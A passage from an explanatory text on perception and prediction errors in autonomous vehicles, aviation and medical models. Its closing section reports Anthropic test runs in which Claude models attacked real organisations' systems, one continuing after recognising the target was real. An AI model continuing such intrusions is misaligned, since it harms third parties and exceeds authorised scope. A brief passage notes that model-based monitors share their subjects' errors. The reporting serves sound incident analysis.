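Not every comparison produces such changes. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) tested older networks such as YOLOv3 and found that the paper's safety score mostly followed mAP, although Faster R-CNN did much worse on safety in one dataset.

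A new ranking is useful only if it predicts driving performance better than the old one. In earlier simulations by Liao and colleagues, the correlation with the collision rate was 0.699 for mAP, 0.806 for NDS and 0.925 for NDS-USC, ignoring the sign. They also trained SparseDrive, a network that both detects objects and plans the car's path, with an added loss that emphasises the near side of objects. Its collision rate in tests on nuScenes fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, averaged over ten training runs, while its NDS fell from 52.43 to 51.46. The version with the higher NDS therefore had the higher collision rate, though both rates were low and the tests used recorded scenes.

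### Dependence on the planner

Flaws in the planner distort a planner-centric score. If the planner never slows down for people waiting at the kerb, removing them from the detections changes nothing, and the detector gets a perfect score despite missing them. *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (2021) warns that the score may change drastically with a different planner, and that a planner trained on true positions may react differently from a real one, which engineers usually tune to the errors of a particular detector. The size of the score is also hard to interpret without examining what the planner did. Philion and colleagues accept that their planner is imperfect. Its most likely position for the car was on average 1.27 metres from the true one.

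*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) provides evidence for the objection. In its simulations, the average distance between plans made from true objects and plans made from detected objects had a correlation of 0.78 with the overall driving score and 0.77 with the number of collisions. Scores derived from mAP had stronger correlations, and NDS had the strongest of the common scores. The results come from a single planner, so a different score might have done best with another one.

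A manufacturer testing a detector with the planner it will use could reasonably want the score to depend on that planner, because the hazard does too. It would have to repeat the evaluation after every change to the planner and check separately for errors that the current planner ignores. The objection to planner-dependent scores is much stronger for a public ranking of detectors that will go into many different cars.

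Scores computed without a planner also rest on assumptions. Kaul and colleagues ignore lanes and traffic rules when deciding which objects could collide with the car, and they say their scores cannot replace tests in which the car reacts. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) separates safe from unsafe misdetections but first filters out hidden objects, which could include a child half hidden by a van. For comparing detectors, it seems safer to use a geometric score alongside mAP and NDS and to test the planner's response separately.

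### Waymo's towed-pickup recall

On 11 December 2023, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix, Arizona, struck a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024), filed with the US road-safety regulator, the tow truck was driving straight ahead in a central turning lane. The pickup hung at an angle behind it and partly blocked the lane to the right. The Waymo car approached in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both impacts were at low relative speed and injured nobody.

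According to Waymo, the defect was that the software might incorrectly predict the motion of a towed vehicle when its rear axle was steered sharply, so that it stayed at an angle instead of following directly behind the tow truck. The recall covered 444 vehicles, all of which received new software between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024. In a statement quoted by Autonomous Vehicle International, the company blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the towed pickup and the tow truck.

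The filing lists the cause as not reported and names only the whole driving system as the component, so it does not establish that a learned component made the error. It does show that a wrong output affected the car's behaviour. The triggering condition was the unusual angle of the towed pickup, the wrong output was the pickup's predicted path, and nothing later in the software compensated for it in time. Because the angle persisted, waiting for a few more frames might not have helped. The second collision shows that a rare condition can cause repeated failures when several cars run the same software.

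The filing does not mention any failure to detect the pickup. If the detector had located it correctly, it would have counted as a success under mAP. PKL would also have been zero, because the true and detected objects would have led to the same plan, even though that plan ended in a collision. A score for this kind of error has to measure the prediction itself. *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022) proposes training motion predictors with more weight on the errors that affect the car's control, and tests this in a driving simulator.

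## Wrong outputs masked by tracking, fusion and redundancy

Many wrong outputs never affect how a car drives because a later stage masks them by correcting, bridging or suppressing them. A tracker can bridge the frames in which a detector misses a person, fusion can fill the gap with data from another sensor, and a redundant model can outvote a wrong one or trigger a fallback. All three work well when errors are scattered but badly when they occur together.

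### Bridging missed frames

The imaginary car's tracker handles every new frame in the same way:

1. It moves each path forward by one frame, or 50 milliseconds, at the person's last estimated velocity.
2. It pairs each new box with the nearest predicted position, provided the two are close enough.
3. For each pair, it corrects the path's position and velocity towards the box.
4. If a path has no box, it keeps the predicted position and counts a miss. After five misses in a row, it drops the path.
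5. If a box has no path, it starts a provisional one, and passes this to the planner only after three successive frames with a box.

Keeping a path alive masks missed people, and waiting for three boxes masks invented ones.

Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in one frame out of ten. If the misses are independent, the probability that it misses her in five given frames in a row is

0.1⁵ = 0.00001

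If each miss makes the next one 90% likely, the probability is

0.1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.066

The miss rate is 10% in both cases, but the clustered misses come in runs that average ten frames. At 20 frames a second, the tracker would drop a visible person's path about once every 93 minutes if the misses were independent, and about once every 8 seconds if they were clustered.

The clustered case is more realistic. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) assumes that frames are strongly correlated until a car has driven about a metre, and mostly uncorrelated after ten metres. These figures are rough, but at 50 km/h the car in this example covers only 70 centimetres between frames, so consecutive frames fall within the strongly correlated range. A longer memory would not solve the problem, because the tracker would have to keep a path for 89 missed frames,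 or almost four and a half seconds, to bring the clustered figure down to 0.00001.

Clustered errors also weaken the check against false detections of people, which requires three boxes in a row. If the detector reports a person who isn't there in 1% of frames at a given spot, and the errors are independent, the probability of three such boxes in a row is one in a million. But a life-size figure on a poster may produce a box in nearly every frame and soon pass the check.

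### Combining two sensors

The fusion stage pairs the camera's paths with the radar's measurements and combines their position estimates. It usually relies more on the camera for direction and on the radar for distance. If low sun hides a woman from the camera, radar measurements can keep her path going.

The software also needs a rule for deciding whether an object exists when only one sensor reports it. Suppose the camera and radar channels each miss 1 in 1,000 real people and report a person in 1 in 1,000 empty scenes. The table shows the results if all their errors are independent.

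| Rule | People missed, per million | False alarms, per million empty scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accept a report from either channel | 1 | 1,999 |
| Require a report from both channels | 1,999 | 1 |
| Require two out of three channels | 3 | 3 |

Accepting a report from either of two channels reduces misses but lets an error in either channel cause a false alarm. Requiring both channels to report reduces false alarms but lets an error in either channel cause a miss. A two-out-of-three vote keeps misses and false alarms low but requires a third channel.

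*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) treats missed objects as the main safety concern and false alarms as a cause of an uncomfortable ride. That view favours accepting a detection from either sensor, which is safer in a car park than on a motorway.

Real detectors don't have such symmetrical errors. In tests on KITTI, *VaLID* (2024) found that laser-based detectors scored better than camera-based ones but reported many objects that weren't there. One of them produced these false detections at every confidence level, so raising the confidence threshold would not have removed them all. The camera-based detectors found some objects that the laser-based ones missed. A camera can therefore add missed objects or help reject false detections, but a single simple rule cannot do both.

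Many cars lack the separate channels that such a rule requires. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* describes the usual design as merging camera, radar and laser data into a single channel. The sensors' fields of view overlap, but the car may depend on all of them, so mud on the camera lens could make the whole channel unreliable. The alternative is to build separate subsystems that can each drive the car safely.

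### Votes, comparisons and monitors

Redundancy can also come from running several programs or models on the same task. With three or more, the system can take a majority vote, but with two it can only detect a disagreement and switch to a safe fallback. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two such two-program systems. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by too much for too long. The crew could still land safely using backup procedures. On Swedish railways, signals turned red if two programs disagreed.

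A driverless car on a motorway has no equivalent of a red signal, because stopping in a traffic lane is itself dangerous. Its designers need a fallback that can keep driving for a while, or a human who can take over in time.

A monitor is usually simpler than the channel it checks, and *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) explains that a simpler monitor can detect only some of the channel's errors. The paper's own monitor checks for errors in position and speed, and uses a second source of sensor data to check for objects that the channel missed or falsely detected.

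### Two channels with a common cause

The figure of one missed person in a million holds only if the two channels' misses are independent. Suppose that 5% of each channel's misses have a common cause, such as a parked van that hides people from both sensors. Out of a million people, both channels miss 50 because of the common cause. Each channel misses another 950 independently, and on average 0.9 people fall into both groups of 950. The combined system therefore misses about 51 people in a million.

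A third channel with the same weakness would reduce this only to 50 in a million. The two-out-of-three vote would miss about 53 people in a million, compared with 3 if the errors were independent. Once a common cause accounts for most of the remaining misses, reducing it helps more than adding channels.

Gottschalk and colleagues give a general approximation for two equally reliable channels:

p_system ≈ ρ × p + p²

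Here p is each channel's probability of error and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if the channels always err together. With p = 0.001 and ρ = 0.05, the formula also gives 51 in a million.

Correlation between redundant channels affects the amount of testing needed as well as the risk. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes how a manufacturer could reduce testing by setting separate targets for redundant channels. It uses a binomial model for independent sensor errors and a beta-binomial model for dependent ones. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that, on their most favourable assumptions, showing directly that a car's perception is safe enough would take 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Two independent channels would reduce this to 52 million, but with a correlation of only 0.01 the number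 would be 37 billion.

Proving that the correlation is low enough also takes a lot of data. If the target for the two channels together is one error in a million, their formula requires between about 3 and 14 million pairs of observations, depending on the confidence level, even if the true correlation is zero. A direct test of the combined system would need roughly as many. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* similarly argues that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must be extremely reliable, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to make up for this.

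Engineers can still look for common causes and include them in the risk calculation. Werling and colleagues give the example of a system that responds to a steering-control failure by braking the car to a stop. On a slippery road, both the steering and the brakes work badly, so the fallback may fail at the same time as the steering. Sensors that work on different physical principles share fewer weaknesses, but Werling and colleagues think that using them cannot remove shared weaknesses entirely.

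Such calculations usually use a fault tree, a diagram that traces a system failure back to combinations of basic causes and normally treats those causes as independent. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) compares a fault tree with a network that can represent links between causes. In its example, dense traffic impairs one of two redundant sensors directly and also makes objects more likely to be hidden from the other. The fault tree could not represent this link. In the network, hidden objects had about 30% more influence on the probability of a missed detection than in the fault tree, but the size of the difference means little because the data are illustrative and do not come from a real car.

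### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson tested whether programs that people write independently also fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to write a program from the same specification without discussing their work with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

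Six of the programs never failed, and the worst succeeded in 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected if they had failed independently. In two of the tests, eight programs failed at once. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so the students' courses do not seem to explain them.

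Some of the programmers had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because a computer's arithmetic has limited precision. More than one allowed for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot 180 when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. That mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, and so lead different people to the same error.

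Knight and Leveson caution that their result comes from one problem and from programs of at most about 1,000 lines. They conclude that redundant programs may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that such programs are useless. Supporters of the technique criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the criticism misstated what they had done.

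### Correlated errors between learned models

Learned models may make the same errors because they were trained on the same images and the same images are hard for them to classify, rather than because programmers shared a misconception. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks to recognise handwritten letters or everyday objects, and varied whether the two networks had the same training data, design and method of setting initial weights. The correlation between their errors was between 0.57 and 0.74. Changing the design or the method of setting initial weights made almost no difference to the correlation, but using separate training data reduced it from 0.71 to 0.58 for letters.

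The lower correlation did not make the pairs safer, because the networks with separate data were also less accurate. If both networks in a pair are equally accurate, the reported figures imply that both would misread about 6.5% of the letters, whether or not they had the same training data. If their errors were independent, both would misread about 1%. Gottschalk and colleagues also trained networks specifically to make different errors. This reduced the average correlation to zero in some cases, but again made the individual networks less accurate. A fair test of diversity therefore has to compare how often both models are wrong, as well as the correlation.

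A vote among copies of one design has the same limitation. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) combined several laser-based detectors by voting. The combined detections matched most of the labelled cars in KITTI but fewer than half in nuScenes, where the detectors had received only about half of the planned training. Voting could not recover cars that most of the detectors missed.

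In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in pairs, measuring how often both chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions they had both got wrong. Among 71 models on Helm, a public leaderboard run by Stanford, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random guesses. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies.

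These figures show how often comparing two models would fail to reveal an error when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. If two language models on Helm are both wrong, a check for disagreement would miss the error about 60% of the time. Kim and colleagues also used some models to mark the answers of others, and the markers scored less accurate models too highly because they accepted errors they shared with those models. A monitor built from a model similar to the one it checks is likely to have the same weakness.

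### Objects that a camera and a laser scanner both miss

Different sensors should share fewer errors than two networks given the same image. Gottschalk and colleagues imitated different sensors by giving networks different views of three-dimensional digits. This reduced the correlation between the networks' errors more than other methods did, but not enough to provide the full benefit of independence.

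*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) compares a camera-only detector with a laser-only detector on real sensor data from the same nuScenes scenes. It records which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The last column below multiplies the two miss rates to give the share of objects both would miss if their errors were independent.

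| Distance | Camera missed | Laser scanner missed | Both missed | Both missed, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% |

At every distance, the two detectors missed the same object more often than they would have if their misses were independent. Within 10 metres, where a miss is most urgent, the observed share of joint misses was nearly twice the predicted one. Adding the second sensor still reduced the share of objects missed in this range from 15.6% for the laser scanner alone to 5.2% for the pair. The figures correspond to correlations between the detectors' misses of about 0.16 within 10 metres and 0.40 overall, below the values for Gottschalk and colleagues' image classifiers.

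The miss rates are much too high for a car, but they describe single frames with no tracker. Cao and colleagues counted only misses, so their results do not show whether the two sensors falsely detect the same objects. They also left out weather and lighting, and have not yet extended the method to radar. A car with radar could have fewer shared misses, though a van can hide a child from all three sensors.

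Hidden objects are probably an important common cause of errors in camera-based and laser-based detectors. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) compared three detectors of each type on nuScenes, and all six did better on more visible objects. Distance affected the camera-based detectors more, while attributes such as a pedestrian's speed had more effect on the laser-based ones. Combining the two types of sensor is therefore more likely to help with a distant pedestrian than with one behind a parked car.

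### Delays, stale paths and new errors

Requiring several successive detections before confirming a pedestrian masks false detections, but it also delays the response to real people. The delay is longest for the people the detector misses most often. If the tracker requires three successive boxes, a detector that finds a pedestrian in 90% of frames needs about four frames on average to confirm her. If it finds someone in dark clothing in only 60% of frames, it needs about nine, during which a car at 50 km/h travels more than six metres. These figures assume that misses are independent.

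Losing an object's tracked path can delay a vehicle's response even after the object is detected again. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) tested what happened when the vehicle ahead vanished from a car's perception on a highway. After gaps of more than 0.4 seconds, the controller treated the vehicle as newly detected when it reappeared. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. In the 2018 Tempe crash, Uber's software similarly discarded a woman's tracking history when it reclassified her.

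Keeping a path for longer is also risky, because the path goes out of date. Suppose a woman is crossing the road at 1.5 metres per second and stops just as the detector loses her. After four missed frames, her predicted position is 30 centimetres too far ahead, which rarely matters. If the tracker kept the path for 89 frames, the error would be almost seven metres, and the planner could treat the place where she is standing as clear. If she had left the road instead of stopping, the car might brake for a pedestrian who was no longer there.

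A mask can also turn correct outputs into wrong ones. When two people pass each other on the pavement, the tracker may pair each person's box with the other's path. The planner then receives the wrong direction of travel for each person, even though the detector located both correctly. A majority vote can overrule the only channel that has detected a child, and a plausibility check can reject a real person who suddenly steps out from behind a van. If engineers looked only at the fused output, they might blame the detector and retrain it, which would not help.

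### Faults hidden behind a mask

Effective masking hides the symptoms that would alert people to a problem. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* notes that fusion can mask a degraded sensor without identifying which sensor is at fault or why. The car therefore needs separate diagnosis. The paper also lists faults that can affect camera, laser scanner and radar alike, such as wrong timestamps and vibration that shifts the sensors relative to one another.

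Suppose a car brakes when either its camera or its radar reports a person, and a loose connector disables the camera. The radar still finds 999 people out of 1,000, so the car seems to drive normally, but its miss rate has risen from one in a million to 1,000 in a million. If the fault goes unnoticed for 1% of driving time, the average miss rate is about 11 in a million, more than ten times the intended rate, even without a common cause of failure.

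A learned component can get worse without any part breaking, and later processing can hide the decline. A retrained detector may miss more people at dusk, while the tracker bridges most of the gaps and the number of hard braking events stays the same. Developers would notice the change only if they measured detections before tracking as well as after it. Recording how many times in a row the detector misses a person is especially useful, because it shows how close the tracker has come to dropping that person's path. For fusion, the equivalent measure is the number of objects that only one channel reported.

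### Masked errors in the hazard log

A hazard log is a project's record of its hazards, their possible causes and the measures against them. Whether a masked error belongs in the log depends partly on which classification an engineer uses. Under Burton's definition, an error is not a safety-related failure if post-processing adequately compensates for it. ISO 21448 is more inclusive because it still classes an insufficiency that is dangerous only in combination with another as a multiple-point insufficiency.

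Logging every masked error would bury the few entries that matter. A detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame out of ten would generate 7,200 entries an hour for a single person in view, and almost none of those errors would have affected the car. But a log that omits masked errors altogether would not show that safety depends on the tracker. An engineer who later shortened the tracker's memory to get rid of phantom objects would have no warning that the change could prevent the car from braking for real people.

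It makes more sense to log the type of error once, as a possible cause of the hazard, and keep the individual cases in test and monitoring data. Burton's analysis supports this approach, since it lists measures that work during operation alongside the errors they address, and covers factors that could make those measures less effective. For the imaginary car, the hazard would be approaching a person in its lane without slowing down, and one cause would be a run of missed detections. The entry would record that the tracker bridges at most four misses in a row, that low sun or a parked van can cause longer runs, and how often the engineers assume such runs happen. If monitoring shows that they happen more often, the team has to reopen the entry, even if no car has yet failed to brake.

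## Correct outputs in the wrong operating context

Tracking, fusion and redundancy can mask wrong outputs, but they have no error to correct when an output matches its reference and the system uses it in conditions the developers did not plan for. One example is the lane-keeping component that accurately measures a removed marking. Whether such cases occur depends on the limits that engineers set for the system's use and on whether anything enforces them.

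### Operational design domains

An operational design domain is the set of conditions for which engineers design a system. For a car, these usually include road type, location, weather, speed and light. In aviation, Kaakai and colleagues start from the operational domain of the whole product, which covers all the foreseeable conditions in which it must work. Engineers allocate some or all of this domain to each subsystem, component and trained model as its own operational design domain. The parameters of an operational design domain can describe the surroundings, the system's own operation, or its health, such as whether it must keep working after a sensor fails.

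A component's domain can be larger than the system's, to leave a margin. It can also be smaller, for example because the training data cover only part of the system's domain, and then another part of the system has to handle the remaining conditions.

Suppose the imaginary car's domain is city streets in daylight at up to 50 km/h, and its detector must report everyone within 50 metres. The detector's output can match the ground truth or fail to match it, both inside and outside this domain.

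| | Output correct | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the domain** | At 40 km/h on a sunny street, the detector boxes a woman who is crossing, and the car slows. | On the same street, the detector misses a man on a mobility scooter. |
| **Outside the domain** | At 100 km/h on a country road, the detector boxes a man in the lane as soon as he is 50 metres away. | On the same road at night, the detector misses him. |

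In the country-road example, the detector meets its requirement in daylight, but the man is still in danger. With the same half-second delay and braking as in the earlier stopping-distance example, the car needs 69 metres to stop and hits him at about 59 km/h. Fewer missed frames would not help, so the engineers have to either keep the function from running at that speed or specify a longer detection range.

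### The Delray Beach crash

In a fatal crash in Delray Beach, Florida, the car was both outside its domain and running software that did not reliably recognise the obstacle. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported its investigation in *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020). Before dawn on 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 was travelling at 111 km/h on a highway with a limit of 89 km/h when a truck pulled out of a farm driveway and crossed its path. About ten seconds earlier, the Tesla's driver had switched on Autopilot, which controls speed and steering under the driver's supervision. Neither he nor the car braked. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver died.

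Tesla's manual said Autopilot was for limited-access highways without cross traffic. This highway had 34 side roads and driveways within five miles, but the software allowed Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. With no vehicle ahead in its lane, the cruise control held the speed the driver had set, which would have been normal on a limited-access highway.

Tesla told investigators that the camera system did not consistently detect and track the truck, and that its detections never matched the radar data. Automatic emergency braking required both sensors to agree. Tesla also said it had not designed this braking function to respond to crossing traffic, so better detection alone might not have triggered it.

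After a similar crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, the NTSB had recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla argued during another investigation that domain limits do not apply to driver-assistance systems, because the driver decides where to use them. That argument relies on drivers knowing the limits and staying attentive. The NTSB noted that these systems can identify the type of road and determine whether it is suitable, so an automatic restriction was feasible. It named the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention as the probable cause, and Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot as a contributing factor.

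### Data categories in an aircraft's take-off

An automatic restriction works only for conditions that engineers have listed and the system can measure. Kaakai and colleagues illustrate a problem with such lists using an aircraft's take-off. A component's specified domain covers speeds from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4, where Mach 1 is the speed of sound, and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There are too few take-off data from below sea level to train a model, so the model's domain starts at sea level. A take-off at 500 feet below sea level is inside the component's domain but outside the model's, so the component has to pass it to another function.

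The scheme separates data developers used in training ("in-sample") from data the model receives only in operation ("out-of-sample"), and also sorts data by their position relative to the domain. Kaakai and colleagues describe possible effects and remedies for each group. The last column below adds the hazard contribution mode that would probably apply if the output were hazardous.

| Data | Example | Possible effect | Likely mode |
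|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal, in-sample | An ordinary take-off from the training data | Poor performance on particular known inputs | Expected with error |
| Nominal, out-of-sample | An ordinary take-off that was not in the training data | Poor performance in some regions of the domain | Expected with error if validation revealed it, otherwise unexpected with error |
| Edge or corner case | A take-off with one or more parameters at their limits | Malfunction at extreme values | Either mode with error |
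| Outlier | A heavy cargo aircraft at Mach 0.5 | Malfunction if the model receives the input | Usually unexpected with error |
| Inlier | A scaling mistake that turns 20,000 feet into 2,000 | A control setting for the wrong altitude | Unexpected, and accurate only by the faulty data |
| Novelty | Unusually warm air, when temperature is not a parameter | A response that suits different conditions | Unexpected and accurate, judged by the listed parameters |

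The remedies differ because some of these data are much easier to recognise than others. A monitor can detect an outlier by comparing it with the domain's limits, then switch to another function. Inliers and novelty data would pass this check because their values look ordinary. A second, independent input may reveal a scaling mistake. For novelty data, the system may be able to catch an output that leaves its permitted range, but otherwise safety depends on whether the developers identified the right parameters.

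An outlier can also show that the domain is wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so the specification either deliberately excludes them or lacks a requirement. Kaakai and colleagues recommend using outliers found in service to revise the domain. Their numbers are illustrative. They say that validating the approach relies largely on agreement within an industry committee and, eventually, on endorsement by regulators.

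### Predictions that depend on past treatment

In medicine, the missing parameter is often treatment. A model trained on hospital records learns what happened to patients under the care they received, so its predictions may not hold if doctors use them to change that care.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe an early example in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. In the 1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their risk. The prediction was correct for patients who would get intensive care, but it would have been dangerous to use it to send patients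 with asthma home without that care.

More test records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same care. The researchers noticed the rule because they could read that model. They decided against a more accurate neural network, which might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see.

The asthma rule would probably have looked wrong once patients sent home began to die. But some harmful models still look accurate after deployment, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues showed in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025). In their hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It uses a model that predicts survival from the tumour's growth rate, and treats only the patients most likely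 to survive six months.

A model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours have a lower chance of survival, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now treating only the patients who do not benefit from it.

### How a harmful model can appear to improve

Suppose the hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Based on past records, the model predicts a 60% chance of survival for the first group and 40% for the second. Radiotherapy makes no difference to survival in the first group but raises it from 20% to 40% in the second.

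| Policy | Survivors, slow-growing tumours | Survivors, fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: radiotherapy for everyone | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| After: radiotherapy only for slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

The last column is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), a common measure of how well a model separates two groups of patients. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For a model with only two possible predictions, van Amsterdam and colleagues' 2023 preprint gives the formula

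AUC = (sensitivity + specificity) ÷ 2

Here sensitivity is the share of survivors who had the higher prediction, and specificity is the share of patients who died who had the lower one:

Before: (60/100 + 60/100) ÷ 2 = 0.60

After: (60/80 + 80/120) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.71

Twenty more patients have died, all in the group with the lower prediction. These deaths have widened the gap in survival between the groups, so the model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before.

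van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general result for a simplified setting. There is one treatment, one yes-or-no outcome and one yes-or-no patient characteristic, and the mix of patients stays the same. Before deployment, the hospital treated everyone or no one. Afterwards, it treats only the group with the higher predicted probability of the outcome. If the outcome is survival and the treatment never reduces it, the AUC cannot fall. Deployment still harms patients if the hospital used to treat everyone and the treatment it withdraws was effective. In their simulations, the AUC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects.

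Conversely, a useful model's AUC can fall when doctors act on its predictions. Suppose that, without treatment, 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 20 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack. Doctors begin treating the high-risk group and prevent 15 of its 40 heart attacks. The AUC falls from 0.62 to 0.54 because the groups now have more similar outcomes. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC alone might withdraw it.

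In both examples, checking calibration (comparing predicted probabilities with observed rates) would reveal a change. The cancer model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% now survive. The heart model predicted a 40% risk of heart attack for a group in which 25% now have one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has made no difference to outcomes. Good calibration after deployment is therefore no evidence of benefit, and poor calibration alone doesn't show whether the model has helped or harmed patients.

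Retraining can make the problem harder to see. If the hospital retrains the cancer model on the new records, the model will predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. The prediction will be well calibrated, but these patients will still not get radiotherapy.

### Missing outcomes and possible remedies

It can be impossible to tell from a patient's record what effect a prediction had. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, discuss patients in a coma whose doctors predict a poor outcome and withdraw life-sustaining treatment. Their deaths appear to confirm the prediction, even if they would have recovered with continued treatment. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) argues that it is also hard to learn from a prediction that changes only how the outcome comes about. In such cases, the ground truth needed to judge the prediction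 does not exist.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital does not offer ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, including some who have had a stem-cell transplant. If ECMO later improves enough to help these patients, the hospital's records will not show it, because none of them receives the treatment.

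Van Amsterdam and colleagues say the best test is a cluster randomised trial, which gives randomly selected caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is easier, but other changes in care may explain the difference. Developers can also build models that estimate the effect of a treatment. Such a model would have identified the patients who benefit from radiotherapy. Building one requires either large, detailed trials or records in which no unmeasured factor influenced both treatment and outcome.

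*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This leaves less data to learn from and requires the hospital to record which decisions the model influenced.

The mathematical results show that harmful models can appear accurate, but not how often this happens in hospitals. Clinicians do use predictions in a similar way. For example, the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer is intended to help them avoid over-treating patients with a poor outlook. Whether the score causes harm depends on whether those patients would have benefited from more treatment.

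### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

A false assumption about the operating context can also come from a system's instructions. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude language models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), each test gave a model a fictional scenario in which it had to break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the models could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that provided the environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that had led to unauthorised access.

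"Right action, wrong context" is a reasonable description of the early part of these runs. The assigned task was to break into a target, which would have harmed nobody in a closed simulation. Such tests often include realistic details, so a realistic target was not clear evidence that the model had left the exercise. The description becomes less accurate once the models had evidence that their targets were real, and they responded differently:

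- Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but continued the attack. In two runs, its reasoning was that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted that its planned action would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation and did not reconsider.
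- An internal research model concluded late in its run that the target was real, and stopped.

Opus 4.7 had correctly identified the context regarding the target, so continuing was a wrong action in a known context. Mythos 5's conclusion that it was in a simulation was itself a wrong output, because the connection was real. The research model's run fits the description best, although Anthropic says that even this model should have stopped sooner.

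Anthropic considers the incidents closer to a failure of test software and operations than to a failure of alignment (the match between a model's behaviour and its developers' intentions). It also says that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever the model believed about its environment. Anthropic is assessing its own models here, and it cautions that the incidents were not a controlled comparison.

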